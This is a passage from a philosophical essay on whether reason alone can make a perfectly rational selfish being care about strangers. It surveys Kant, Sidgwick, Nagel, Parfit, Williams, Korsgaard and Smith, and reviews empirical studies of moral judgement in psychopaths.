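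Kant would answer that a rational being acts on reasons, and that a reason has to hold for anyone in the same circumstances. This is close to Clarke's equity rule, which the selfish reasoner could satisfy by saying that every being has reason to pursue only its own happiness. Kant's test is stricter, because the being must be able to will that others refuse to help it, as well as accept that their refusal would be reasonable. It can't will this, since it wants their help. It could reply that it was only deciding what to do itself, not making laws for anyone else. To answer that, Kant needs to show that anyone who acts on reasons is committed to making such laws.

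Beings that need nothing also pose a difficulty. If help is worth 0 units to the being instead of 20, it loses 10 when everyone helps and nothing when nobody does. It could then happily will universal refusal. Kant says that a case could arise in which the man needs "the love and sympathetic participation of others", and this is true of any human being. It might not be true of someone whose advantage in strength over his neighbours matched ours over Hume's defenceless creatures.

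Kant has another way of stating the moral law that avoids this difficulty, which is that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He argues that if other people are ends in themselves, I ought to make their ends my own as far as I can, whether or not I ever need them. (Christine Korsgaard has turned this idea into an argument addressed to people who value only their own ends.)

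### The being that never suspects a moral law

In the preface to *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), published eight years after the *Groundwork*, Kant says that a man needs no "incentive other than the law itself" to do his duty. But a note early in the book (Academy edition, vol. 6, p. 26) seems to point the other way.

Kant distinguishes two of what he calls our predispositions to good. Humanity includes the use of reason to compare our lives with other people's and judge how happy we are. Personality is the capacity to treat the moral law as a sufficient motive by itself. In the note, he explains that he counts these separately because, as far as we can tell, having reason doesn't imply that a being can be moved to act merely by recognizing that some maxims are fit to be universal laws. The most rational being in the world might still act only on incentives that came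 from its inclinations. It might think as carefully as possible about what would bring the greatest total satisfaction and how to get it, and never even suspect that there was a moral law that commands absolutely. Kant adds that if we didn't find this law within ourselves, we could never work it out by clever reasoning.

That very nearly describes the selfish reasoner. It differs from Hutcheson's account of a nature with only selfish affections mainly in vocabulary.

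The note doesn't contradict the *Groundwork*, because Kant uses "rational" in different senses in the two places. The being in the note is rational in that it can calculate, predict and plan. The rational beings bound by the moral law also have what Kant calls pure practical reason, which can determine what they do without the help of any inclination. The rule against lying can hold for every being of that kind, human or not, without holding for every being that can plan.

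The note is harder to reconcile with the last part of the *Groundwork*. Kant argues there that a being with reason and a will has to think of itself as free whenever it acts, and that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. If this argument applied to everyone who deliberates, the calculating being could discover the moral law by thinking about its own deliberation. Kant seems to have stopped relying on this kind of argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he says that our awareness of the moral law is a fact of reason, which we can't derive from anything we knew before. Scholars disagree about how far he changed his mind, but the note fits the later book better.

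Kant qualifies his claim with the words "as far as we can tell." He says that we can't infer the moral law from the mere fact that a being reasons, which leaves open whether a calculating being without a moral law exists or is even possible. Perhaps every being that can reason about its happiness also has pure practical reason, for some cause that we can't see. But we couldn't prove this by pointing out how intelligent the being is.

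This concedes a great deal to Hutcheson. As far as Kant can show, the selfish reasoner might never judge benevolence reasonable, however long it thought about the strangers. Nor would it seem to be making a mistake. Reid could say that a being with no conscience was missing a truth, just as a blind man misses colours that are really there. Kant can't easily say this, because he thinks the moral law binds us as a law of our own reason, and this being's reason would contain no such law.

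Kant doesn't concede that the missing thing is an affection. He thinks we find in ourselves a command that applies whatever we want and makes us aware that we could resist all our inclinations together. A fondness for strangers doesn't fit that description. A follower of Hutcheson could answer that we have still found something in ourselves that another perfect reasoner might lack, and that this is what Hutcheson meant by a constitution.

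Kant did not think any human being could use the note as an excuse. In the *Groundwork* he says that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to thinking at all, wishes he were honest and kind when someone shows him examples of honesty and kindness, and that only his inclinations stop him from becoming so. Such a man already knows the moral law, so he isn't the being Kant describes in the note.

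## Whether reason can judge ultimate ends

Everyone from Clarke to Kant could agree that the selfish reasoner would know how much the strangers were suffering and how easily it could help them. They disagreed about whether it could also discover that something besides its own happiness was worth pursuing. Hutcheson and Hume thought it couldn't, because we can't reason our way to what we want for its own sake. Hutcheson's main argument was that our reasons for wanting things eventually run out.

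### What the regress proves

He was right that the answers run out. An endless series of purposes is impossible, as he said, but the answers could also go in a circle, as when a man says he works to eat and eats to work. If the man had nothing to add, we still wouldn't know why he wanted either, so he must want at least one thing for itself.

Wanting something for no further reason doesn't settle whether it is worth wanting. A woman may infer that the bank is shut from her belief that it is Sunday, but she can't have inferred all her beliefs from other beliefs. Some of her starting points may still be more reasonable than others. Suppose that, for no further reason, one man believes that a whole is greater than its part and another believes that he will win the lottery. Neither can cite a premise, but only the second is being foolish. In the same way, two beings could each want something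 for no further reason, and one of them could still have the better end.

Henry Sidgwick makes a similar point about principles in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874). Nobody can prove a first principle by inferring it from premises, because the premises would then be the real first principles. So a rationalist can follow Burnet and say that the reasons for helping the strangers end in a self-evident truth rather than in a bare desire. Hutcheson can't object that this truth has no further reason to support it, since his ultimate desires have none either.

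He can object that beliefs have a standard that desires lack. The man with the lottery ticket is foolish because his belief is almost certainly false, and Hume said that a passion can't be false. In *Reason and Desire*, Michael Smith (1988) explains the standard for beliefs: we ought to believe what is true and infer new beliefs from old ones in ways that lead from truths to truths. A rationalist needs a similar standard for ends. The obvious candidate is being worth pursuing, but the two sides disagree about whether anything is worth pursuing apart from what somebody wants, and the regress argument can't settle that disagreement.

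### Self-love needs a reason too

Hutcheson noticed that nobody had offered a reason for desiring one's own happiness. Sidgwick turned this into a challenge to the egoist. If the egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, we may equally ask him why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year.

Suppose a being can have 3 units of happiness for itself today, 5 units for itself next year, or 8 units for a stranger. A being that cares only about the present would take the 3, a selfish reasoner would wait for the 5, and an impartially benevolent being would give the stranger the 8. The selfish reasoner may find the benevolent being's choice baffling, but its own choice is just as baffling to the being that cares only about the present. That being cares no more about its own future happiness than the selfish reasoner cares about the stranger's.

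Sidgwick thought that if a person is only a series of connected feelings, as some followers of Hume believed, it is especially hard to see why one part of the series should care more about a later part than about somebody else's series. He didn't press the point, because common sense doesn't require reasons for pursuing one's own interest.

None of this gives a reason for benevolence. We can treat the two desires alike by saying, as Hume did, that neither has a reason behind it, or by saying that both do, as Price did when he derived both from knowing what happiness is. The argument is the biggest problem for the popular view that selfishness is good sense but benevolence needs a special justification. People who hold this view can say that pursuing one's own happiness is self-evidently reasonable, but then they can't reject benevolence merely because its defenders call it self-evident.

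### Sidgwick's two egoists

Sidgwick thought that we can argue some egoists out of their position, depending on what they claim. One kind of egoist says that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. Sidgwick replies that an equal amount of anyone else's happiness is just as important a part of the general good. If this egoist thinks his happiness is worth pursuing because it is good in that sense, he ought to pursue everyone's.

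A more cautious egoist says only that he ought to take his own happiness as *his* ultimate end. Sidgwick found no argument that would change this end. We can only show the egoist that keeping moral rules is in his interest. The selfish reasoner may not even share the egoist's conviction about what he ought to do, and may simply want to be happy without any opinion about whether it ought to.

G. E. Moore thought that even the cautious egoist was mistaken. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he calls it absurd to conclude that egoism is rational, and complains that Sidgwick never explains what "the ultimate rational end for himself" means. Moore held that if my happiness is good at all, it is simply good, and so gives everybody a reason to promote it. This seems too quick. We can understand the claim that a dinner would be good for the selfish reasoner and not for the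 strangers, since only the selfish reasoner would enjoy it. But Moore can fairly ask the selfish reasoner why this makes the dinner the rational choice.

Sidgwick defended the cautious egoist by arguing that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental". Each person is concerned with the quality of his own life in a way that he is not concerned with the quality of other people's, and Sidgwick didn't see how anyone could prove that this makes no difference to what it is rational for him to pursue. Sidgwick himself held that even someone who sees that benevolence is reasonable may think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. He therefore thought that morality could be completely rational only if duty and self-interest never really conflicted, and he admitted that nobody could prove this from experience.

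A just God who rewarded virtue would remove the conflict, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics alone could establish that such a God exists. Without that assurance, he concluded, reason would be divided against itself when duty and interest conflicted, and our stronger non-rational impulses would decide what we did. The dinner case is such a conflict, because no reward depends on the choice. If the selfish reasoner saw everything Sidgwick saw, it would judge that the strangers' happiness was as worthy of pursuit as its own, but also that it would be irrational to give up its own. All its impulses favour eating the dinner, so it would do so, and Sidgwick couldn't say that it had chosen irrationally.

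This deadlock is strange when a single dinner is weighed against more than eighty years of illness. If both considerations are reasons, we would expect their size to matter. Sidgwick reaches the deadlock by treating any sacrifice of one's own happiness, however small, as irrational. An opponent can reject that and still accept that a person's own happiness has a special claim on him.

### From next year to other people

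In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel used the comparison between other times and other people to argue for benevolence. Suppose a woman knows that she will be in Italy in six weeks and will need to speak Italian there. She has a reason to start learning it now, Nagel says, even if she feels no wish to. She could deny this only by treating the present as the one time that counts, when it is just one time among others that are equally real. His argument about other people runs roughly as follows:

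1. When I am in pain, I judge that I have a reason to stop it.
2. I can also think about myself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real.
3. When I do, I should be able to make the same judgement about whoever is in pain, and it should be just as capable of moving me.
4. So the reason doesn't depend on the pain being mine. Anybody who can stop the pain has a reason to stop it.

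Nagel thinks that someone who rejects the third step is in practice a kind of solipsist, because he can't fully apply the judgements he makes as "I" to himself considered as merely someone. As Smith restates the resulting principle, if someone wants something I can help bring about, then so far as I am rational I want to help. The strangers want to be well, and the selfish reasoner can make them well. On Nagel's view, the reasoner would therefore judge benevolence reasonable and be moved to help, and would be making a mistake if it weren't.

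The selfish reasoner doesn't think that it is the only real person, though. It can reply to Nagel much as it could to Clarke, with the impersonal judgement that anyone in pain has a reason to stop *his own* pain. Nagel would answer that this judgement can't move the reasoner as its original judgement could. But the reasoner can say that it was only ever moved by its own pain, not by pain in general. The comparison with time doesn't remove this difficulty, because the woman who learns Italian will benefit from it herself.

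Nagel later narrowed his conclusion. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he accepts that some reasons depend on whose they are. A man who wants to climb a mountain has a reason to climb it, for example, but other people have no reason to help him up. Nagel still thinks that pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. That claim is enough to condemn the selfish reasoner, but it rests more on what we find when we think about pain than on a general argument that all reasons must be impersonal.

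### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, offered a simpler case against Hume in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He describes a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Given the choice, the man would pick agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows the agony will be his and will be just as bad as on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he will mind it as much as anyone would. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational. If it is, Hume was wrong to say that a preference can be contrary to reason only through a false belief or a badly chosen means.

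Sharon Street, an American philosopher, defended the man in a paper that Richard Chappell discusses in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She argues that he looks less irrational when we imagine him in detail. If his preferences change at midnight, on Monday he books a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to escape from it, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. So she imagines another man, Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. He has the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals and doesn't really suffer, so it would be quite sensible for him to have his operations on Tuesdays.

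Chappell replies that Indy cares about whether he suffers and not about what day it is. If we locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that his pain had stopped bothering him. To separate the two concerns, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from it. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

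Chappell has shown that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. But he acknowledges that he still relies on intuition to call the original man irrational. Street doesn't think such intuitions reveal truths that hold for every possible agent. In her view, what a being has reason to do depends on what it values. She accepts this even for a perfectly consistent Caligula who values other people's suffering above everything else. So she would say that a consistent selfish reasoner has no reason to spare the strangers and makes no mistake by eating its dinner.

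Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, the selfish reasoner doesn't seem to be making the same mistake as his man. The day of the week doesn't affect what a pain is like or who has to bear it, but whether a pain is its own or a stranger's does matter to the selfish reasoner, because it has to bear only its own. Parfit's case may show that reason can rule out some ultimate concerns, which is more than Hume allowed, but a rationalist needs a further argument to show that reason rules out pure self-love.

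### Reasons that nothing in us could lead to

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could reach a motive for doing it by deliberating from motives he already has. Williams called such reasons internal. In *Internal and external reasons*, reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he gives the example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and thinks that a bottle of petrol contains gin. The man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, though he thinks he has. So what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we had the facts right, not just on what we want now.

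People also make statements about external reasons, which would apply to someone whatever his motives were. Williams concludes that these statements are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insists that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family is giving him a reason, he must be able to act on it, and to do that he would have to come to believe in it and so acquire a new motive. A moving speech might give him that motive, but a believer in external reasons needs him to acquire it by deliberating correctly, and Owen has no existing motive to deliberate from. Williams therefore says it is "bluff" for the family to call Owen irrational.

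He says we can't generally show that a person with only egoistic motives is irrational in not pursuing other people's good. We can still call such a person selfish, inconsiderate or cruel, but "the trouble with the egoistic person is not characteristically irrationality." The selfish reasoner would therefore have no reason to help the strangers, and its failure to help them, if we call that a mistake, wouldn't be a mistake in reasoning.

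This answer is less definite than it looks, because Williams counts many things as deliberation. They include finding a way to fit two aims into one day, deciding what would make an evening entertaining, and imagining an outcome so fully that one gains or loses a desire for it. He says there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". If the selfish reasoner pictured the strangers' illness vividly and found that it wanted to end the illness, Williams could say that it had a reason to help all along. We can rule this out by adding that nothing the reasoner imagined would affect it, but the verdict then follows partly from how we described the reasoner.

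### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, answered Williams in a 1986 paper. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains that she distinguishes content scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason supplies any principles to guide our choices, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason can move us to act. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism gives no independent reason to doubt practical reason. A reason must be able to move people insofar as they are rational, but rage, grief or illness can stop someone from acting on a reason he recognizes. So a consideration can be a reason even when it fails to move somebody. Williams has also not ruled out that every rational being has, among its existing motives, a capacity to be moved by principles of reason.

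Hume's followers may need a principle of this kind themselves. Smith gives the example of a man who wants to buy a Picasso and believes the painting in front of him is one, but has no desire to buy it, though nothing else he wants counts against buying it. The man may have no false beliefs and may draw all the right conclusions from the ones he has, Smith points out. If he is irrational, it is because he doesn't want the means to his end. Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason?*, reports that rationalists have taken this further, arguing that the rule that we should take the means to our ends can't depend on any particular desire, because it applies whatever we desire.

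Humeans can explain practical irrationality. According to *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, seeing or vividly imagining something we want can give that desire more force than it usually has, so that we act against what we want on the whole. In any case, as Smith says, someone can accept a rule of reason about means, which the selfish reasoner follows perfectly, and still deny that reason tells us which ends to have.

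The selfish reasoner is an awkward case for Korsgaard because nothing seems to be interfering with its reasoning. It is calm and healthy and has all the facts, but it doesn't care about others. If a requirement of reason must be able to move anyone in that condition, benevolence doesn't look like one. Smith considers the possibility that a person who isn't angry, ill or distracted might still be incapable of responding to such a requirement. But a rationalist who allows this has to give up the principle, which Korsgaard shares with Williams, that whatever reason requires of us could move us if we deliberated well. Smith wasn't sure whether a rationalist should reject the possibility or the principle.

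Russell objects that Korsgaard never explains how reason moves anyone. She says that rational people are moved by their reasons just as they are convinced by good arguments. He answers that a belief is a view of the world, whereas an action changes something in it, and we want to know what moves us to act. Dampness may explain why a flame fails to light something, but we can also ask how flames make dry things burn. Hume's answer was that a desire moves us to act. Korsgaard could say that this only raises a further question, since Hume had no deeper explanation of why a desire for an end should produce a desire for the means.

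Even if Korsgaard is right about motives, her 1986 argument shows only that the selfish reasoner *would* be moved if reason required benevolence. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she tries to show that reason does require it, by developing Kant's idea that other people are ends in themselves:

1. A being that can reflect on its desires has to decide whether they give it reasons.
2. If the selfish reasoner decides that its desire for the dinner is a reason to eat it, it treats the dinner as worth having because it has chosen it.
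3. So it treats itself, as a being that chooses ends, as a source of value.
4. The strangers are also beings that choose ends.
5. So it must treat their ends as worth pursuing too.

The selfish reasoner could avoid the argument from the start, as it could with Clarke's equity rule, by having no view about what is worth having. Or it could reject the conclusion by saying that its choices make things valuable only for it, and the strangers' choices only for them. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, are essentially public, so nobody can have reasons that are purely their own. But the selfish reasoner could understand the strangers' reasons without sharing them, as a spy can understand the enemy's.

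### Would perfect reasoners want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to show how reason could judge ultimate ends. He explains in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) that he thought we can criticize a desire if it depends on ignorance or error, or if it doesn't fit into a general, coherent and unified set of desires. But two people's desires could survive all such criticism and still differ, which would make them look arbitrary. He therefore added that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires had survived this criticism would want it.

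Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith hasn't justified either of two separate claims: that there are no reasons for action unless fully rational beings would converge in their desires, and that we can be fairly confident they would. The selfish reasoner shows why such confidence is hard to justify. Suppose it meets a benevolent being that is equally well informed and consistent. If they would come to agree, Smith still has to show that the selfish being would change its mind and the benevolent one wouldn't. Consistency alone doesn't seem to favour benevolence, since the desires of a being that wants only its own happiness are about as unified as desires can be. If they would never agree, then on Smith's theory neither has a reason to pursue its end, so self-love is no more reasonable than benevolence.

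Smith now says that this approach is a dead end. He still believes that morality is a matter of reason, but he starts from what it is to be an agent. Someone who attends to the question of whether she can know anything by reflection alone discovers that she exists. Since attending to a question is something she does, she also discovers that she is an agent, a being with the capacities to find out what the world is like and to satisfy her desires in it. He claims that all reflective agents are subject to moral requirements because they are beings of this kind. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) he says that this yields two principles that we have to weigh against each other, one resembling a rule about how we may treat people and the other a demand for good consequences.

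An earlier version of the argument, from a 2013 paper by Smith, shows how this might apply to the strangers. Smith argued that an ideal agent, fully able to gain knowledge and satisfy its desires, must want not to interfere with these capacities and to help agents have them, whether the agent is its own later self or somebody else. Since the selfish reasoner is an agent, if Smith is right it has a reason to spare the strangers, at least insofar as their illness stops them from thinking and acting, and it is mistaken to ignore that reason. But it is easier to see why an agent must care about its own capacities than about anyone else's, because the selfish reasoner will rely on its own capacities tomorrow and never on the strangers'. Like Nagel, Smith has to extend the argument from one's own future to other people, and the selfish reasoner can reject that step here too.

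### Does the case beg the question?

A rationalist might object that the thought experiment assumes its conclusion. If we stipulate that the selfish reasoner will want only its own happiness however long it thinks, we have already assumed that reasoning gives it no new desires.

How serious this is depends on the kind of rationalist. Those Smith calls belief-rationalists hold that certain beliefs produce a new desire in a rational being without help from an old one, so believing that people are suffering and that one can help is enough to make one want to help. A belief-rationalist can accept that the selfish reasoner starts with only selfish desires, but will say that it can't remain purely selfish once it thinks about the strangers. Desire-rationalists hold that a fully rational being already wants everyone's desires satisfied, because reason requires it to. On their view the selfish reasoner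 was never fully rational, and our description is a contradiction, like a description of a perfect mathematician who can't see that two and three make five.

We can make the case fairer by describing only how the being begins and leaving open what it will want at the end. At the start, its only ultimate desire is for its own happiness. It makes no mistakes in logic, arithmetic or prediction, and it may think about the strangers for as long as it likes. A belief-rationalist should accept this description. A desire-rationalist will still say that something is wrong with the being from the start, but now has to say what, since we have ruled out all the ordinary faults.

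With this change, the selfish reasoner is no longer evidence for Hutcheson. He can consistently describe it eating the dinner after a thousand years of thought, but Price can just as consistently describe it giving the dinner up after five minutes. A rationalist also cannot win by saying that perfect reasoning includes seeing that other people's happiness is worth pursuing, because that is what he was supposed to show.

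Sidgwick thought that if two people disagree about a supposedly self-evident principle, and neither has more reason to suspect the other's judgement than his own, both should become less confident. An imaginary being can't disagree with us in this way, because we decide what it thinks. A real person who reasoned as well as anyone else but saw nothing worth pursuing in other people's happiness would be a more serious problem for the rationalists.

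## People who reason but seem not to care: the evidence from psychopathy

Reid wasn't sure that anyone without a conscience had ever existed, but doctors have described people rather like this since the eighteenth century. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea to the American physician Benjamin Rush, who wrote in 1786 about a man called Servin. Servin was a prodigy in science and art but had no grasp of moral rules.

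The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley gave the modern account of what psychologists now call psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). He compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man who doesn't know what he is missing, and who "can repeat the words and say glibly that he understands". According to the philosopher Zarpentine, if there are rational amoralists, people who reason properly but have no regard for morality, it becomes hard to maintain that morality's demands are demands of reason. Psychopaths are the usual candidates for rational amoralists.

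Suppose a psychopath says that he knows it is wrong to rob an old woman, and then robs her without any reluctance. If motivational internalism is true, a rational man who sincerely judged this would be at least slightly reluctant, so an internalist has to describe him in one of three ways:

- He doesn't really judge that robbing her is wrong, and is only repeating what other people say.
- He does judge it, but he is irrational.
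- He is slightly moved by the judgement, but he wants the money more.

If all three descriptions are false, so is internalism. Hume would choose the first. The cautious rationalist, who separates judgement from motive, doesn't need any of them to be true. So we would like to know whether psychopaths make moral judgements, and whether anything is wrong with their reasoning.

### What the diagnosis measures

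The standard measure of psychopathy is the revised Psychopathy Checklist, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads his records, and scores him from 0 to 2 on each of twenty items. Researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores at least 30 out of 40.

Some items concern feelings and dealings with other people, such as shallow emotions, lack of remorse and superficial charm. Others concern an impulsive and antisocial way of life. None tests whether a person understands moral reasons. The total can also hide large differences between people. Someone who scored 0 for remorselessness, shallow emotion and lack of empathy could still reach 34 on the other seventeen items, and so count as a psychopath while having the feelings that philosophers suppose he lacks. These differences may affect the results. *Rational,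 emotional, or both* reports that, among 60 offenders, different components of psychopathy predicted opposite moral decisions.

Many studies give students or members of the public a questionnaire about traits such as callousness, and compare people with higher and lower scores, instead of studying diagnosed psychopaths. Most high scorers are probably only rather callous, so we learn less from their answers about someone with no concern for others.

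### Hitting people and talking in class

Developmental psychologists have a simple test of whether children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* credits Elliot Turiel and his collaborators with the research that brought the distinction to philosophers' attention. Levy (2014) describes the results in *Psychopaths and blame*: children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says.

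In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave adult psychopaths a version of this test. He described eight playground incidents, four that broke moral rules and four that broke conventional ones. He asked whether each act was permissible, and whether it would be permissible if the teacher had allowed it. Unlike offenders who scored low on psychopathy, the psychopaths as a group didn't draw the usual distinction, although Blair had matched the two groups for intelligence.

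Blair had expected psychopaths to treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead, they tended to say that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. On the usual explanation, as Levy describes it, psychopaths don't empathise with victims, so they don't see suffering as a reason not to hurt people even when an authority permits it. This might explain why hitting didn't seem special to them, but not why they treated both acts as wrong regardless of permission. Sackris suggests that men held in a psychiatric hospital had good reason to look especially moral. A wish to impress their doctors could explain their answers whether or not they could tell which rules mattered most.

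The study was also very small. Blair tested ten psychopaths, and according to Sackris only six of them failed to draw the distinction.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, changed the test so that condemning everything would no longer help. They made 109 prisoners, with varying degrees of psychopathy, choose whether each act was a moral wrong or a conventional one. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some individual components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. They were right to be cautious, because a prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering what people get most upset about.

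Sackris slightly overstates the case when he says that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed. One of the studies he lists, by Dolan and Fullam (2010), partially replicated it in young offenders. Those high in psychopathic traits drew the distinction as well as the others under the ordinary rules, but less sharply than those with moderate scores under modified rules. Another study on his list used moral dilemmas, which don't test whether people draw this distinction.

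### The footbridge and the switch

That study, by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), has become the best-known evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Its dilemmas all involve harming someone, usually to save several others. In one, you can flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In another, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man, and many psychologists think this is because pushing him arouses a stronger emotion. If so, people with weak emotions might find the two cases more alike.

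The researchers gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record, all in the Netherlands. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than with their own hands, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire about matters such as keeping promises and not stealing, either. But a separate stress test supported the claim that the psychopaths' emotions were weaker, since levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths.

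With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the eleven dilemmas about personally harming one person to help others, the psychopaths were on average more willing than the other groups to do the harm, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them. The researchers also used a cut-off of 26 on the checklist, lower than the usual 30.

The wording of the dilemmas is a bigger problem. The researchers asked "Would you" do it, and treated the answers as judgements about what is permissible. But someone can think an act is wrong and still say they would do it, which is the possibility we want to test. A few dilemmas were about harming someone for one's own benefit, and all the groups said they were less willing to do this than to harm one person for the sake of others. That answer is hard to take at face value from the psychopaths, since about four of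 the fourteen had committed murder.

Tassy and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, separated the two questions. Among 102 French university students, those with strong psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do but not in what they judged acceptable. The cautious rationalist would expect this pattern. But the participants were students, and an internalist could say that those with strong traits were still moved by their judgements, but less than other people are.

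### What the reviews find

In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They included studies of dilemmas and of moral reasoning, but no studies of the distinction between moral and conventional rules. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so psychopathy scores accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas alone and 0.10 for moral reasoning. The result for moral reasoning was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract implies that it was.

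The true relation may be even weaker, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. But it could be stronger among diagnosed psychopaths, since only about a tenth of participants came from forensic or psychiatric samples. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between types of sample, but had little statistical power to detect one.

They also counted a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of a moral deficit, though a philosopher might not. Clarke thought the greatest good is always the fittest to be chosen, and someone who only counted lives might push the man off the footbridge. But people can also be willing to push him because they care less about killing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, describes a method that separates sensitivity to consequences from sensitivity to moral norms. People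 with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to norms. Some studies find them less sensitive to consequences too, and others find no difference, so their answers don't seem to come from greater concern for the five people on the track.

Marshall and colleagues separately analysed questionnaires that ask which considerations matter to people when they make moral judgements. People with more psychopathic traits tended to give less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and to fairness (−0.17). Gay and colleagues (2018) studied 121 students and 205 local residents in *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*. They likewise found that people with more psychopathic traits were less concerned about harm and justice, but they found no deficit in moral judgement. Their finding of less concern isn't independent support, because Marshall and colleagues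 appear to have included the same two samples before Gay and colleagues published them.

A systematic review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020), which Sackris cites, covered 25 years of research on clinically diagnosed psychopaths and concluded that they were as capable of moral judgement as comparison groups. The evidence now suggests that psychopaths can tell right from wrong in the ordinary sense of giving the expected answers. But they seem to give less weight to harm, and the tests may not detect everything they lack. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found that psychopathic traits in members of the public affected judgements about causing fear, but had little effect on judgements about causing physical harm. They argue that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, and that people could answer them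 without responding to a victim's distress.

### Nichols's argument and the replies

Before most of these results appeared, the American philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's work to argue in 2002 that psychopaths threaten moral rationalism. The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. If moral judgement comes from reason, people with defective moral judgement should also have some defect of reason that explains it.
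2. Psychopaths have defective moral judgement, because they don't distinguish moral rules from conventional ones as other people do.
3. They don't seem to have a defect of reason that would explain this. Offenders of similar intelligence do draw the distinction.
4. They do have a defect of feeling.
5. So moral judgement depends on feeling and doesn't come from reason alone.

Some good evidence supports the fourth step. In 1997 Blair and three colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and measured how much their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. These prisoners reacted less than other prisoners to crying faces, but no differently to threatening pictures, such as a snake or a shark. The selfish reasoner might react in much the same way, because other people's tears, unlike a shark, could not hurt it.

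Sackris doubts that anyone could have a purely moral defect of this kind. He argues that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, and that if psychopaths' emotions were weak, they should also have trouble choosing food or clothes. Studies that look for the damaged part of a psychopath's brain have indeed given conflicting results. But a person can have normal feelings about food and threats without being distressed by other people's distress. If moral judgement depends on that response, lacking it could impair moral judgement even if the brain has no separate moral faculty.

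The second step is now the weakest. If psychopaths can draw the distinction, Nichols has no defect of judgement to explain. The evidence would then count more against Hume, because people with weak feelings would be making the judgements he thought consisted of feelings. Cima and colleagues similarly rejected the view that moral judgements about dilemmas require normal emotions.

Rationalists have mostly attacked the third step. *Moral unreason* (Maibom, 2005) argues that psychopaths' practical reason is impaired, and that rationalists can therefore explain their moral deficits as well as sentimentalists can. *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism* (Kennett, 2006) also concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. The diagnosis gives this reply some support, since it includes impulsiveness and irresponsibility. Psychopaths often harm their own prospects as well as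 other people's, so they are poor examples of a being that pursues its own happiness without mistakes.

Hume would answer that imprudence isn't contrary to reason, provided the person knows what he is doing. A rationalist who relies on psychopaths' imprudence has to reject that, or show that psychopaths also choose the wrong means to their ends. But even if psychopaths reason badly about their own lives, this might not be why they are indifferent to other people. Plenty of gamblers and drug addicts ruin themselves and still love their children. Zavaliy argues in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people irrational is either factually false or conceptually problematic.

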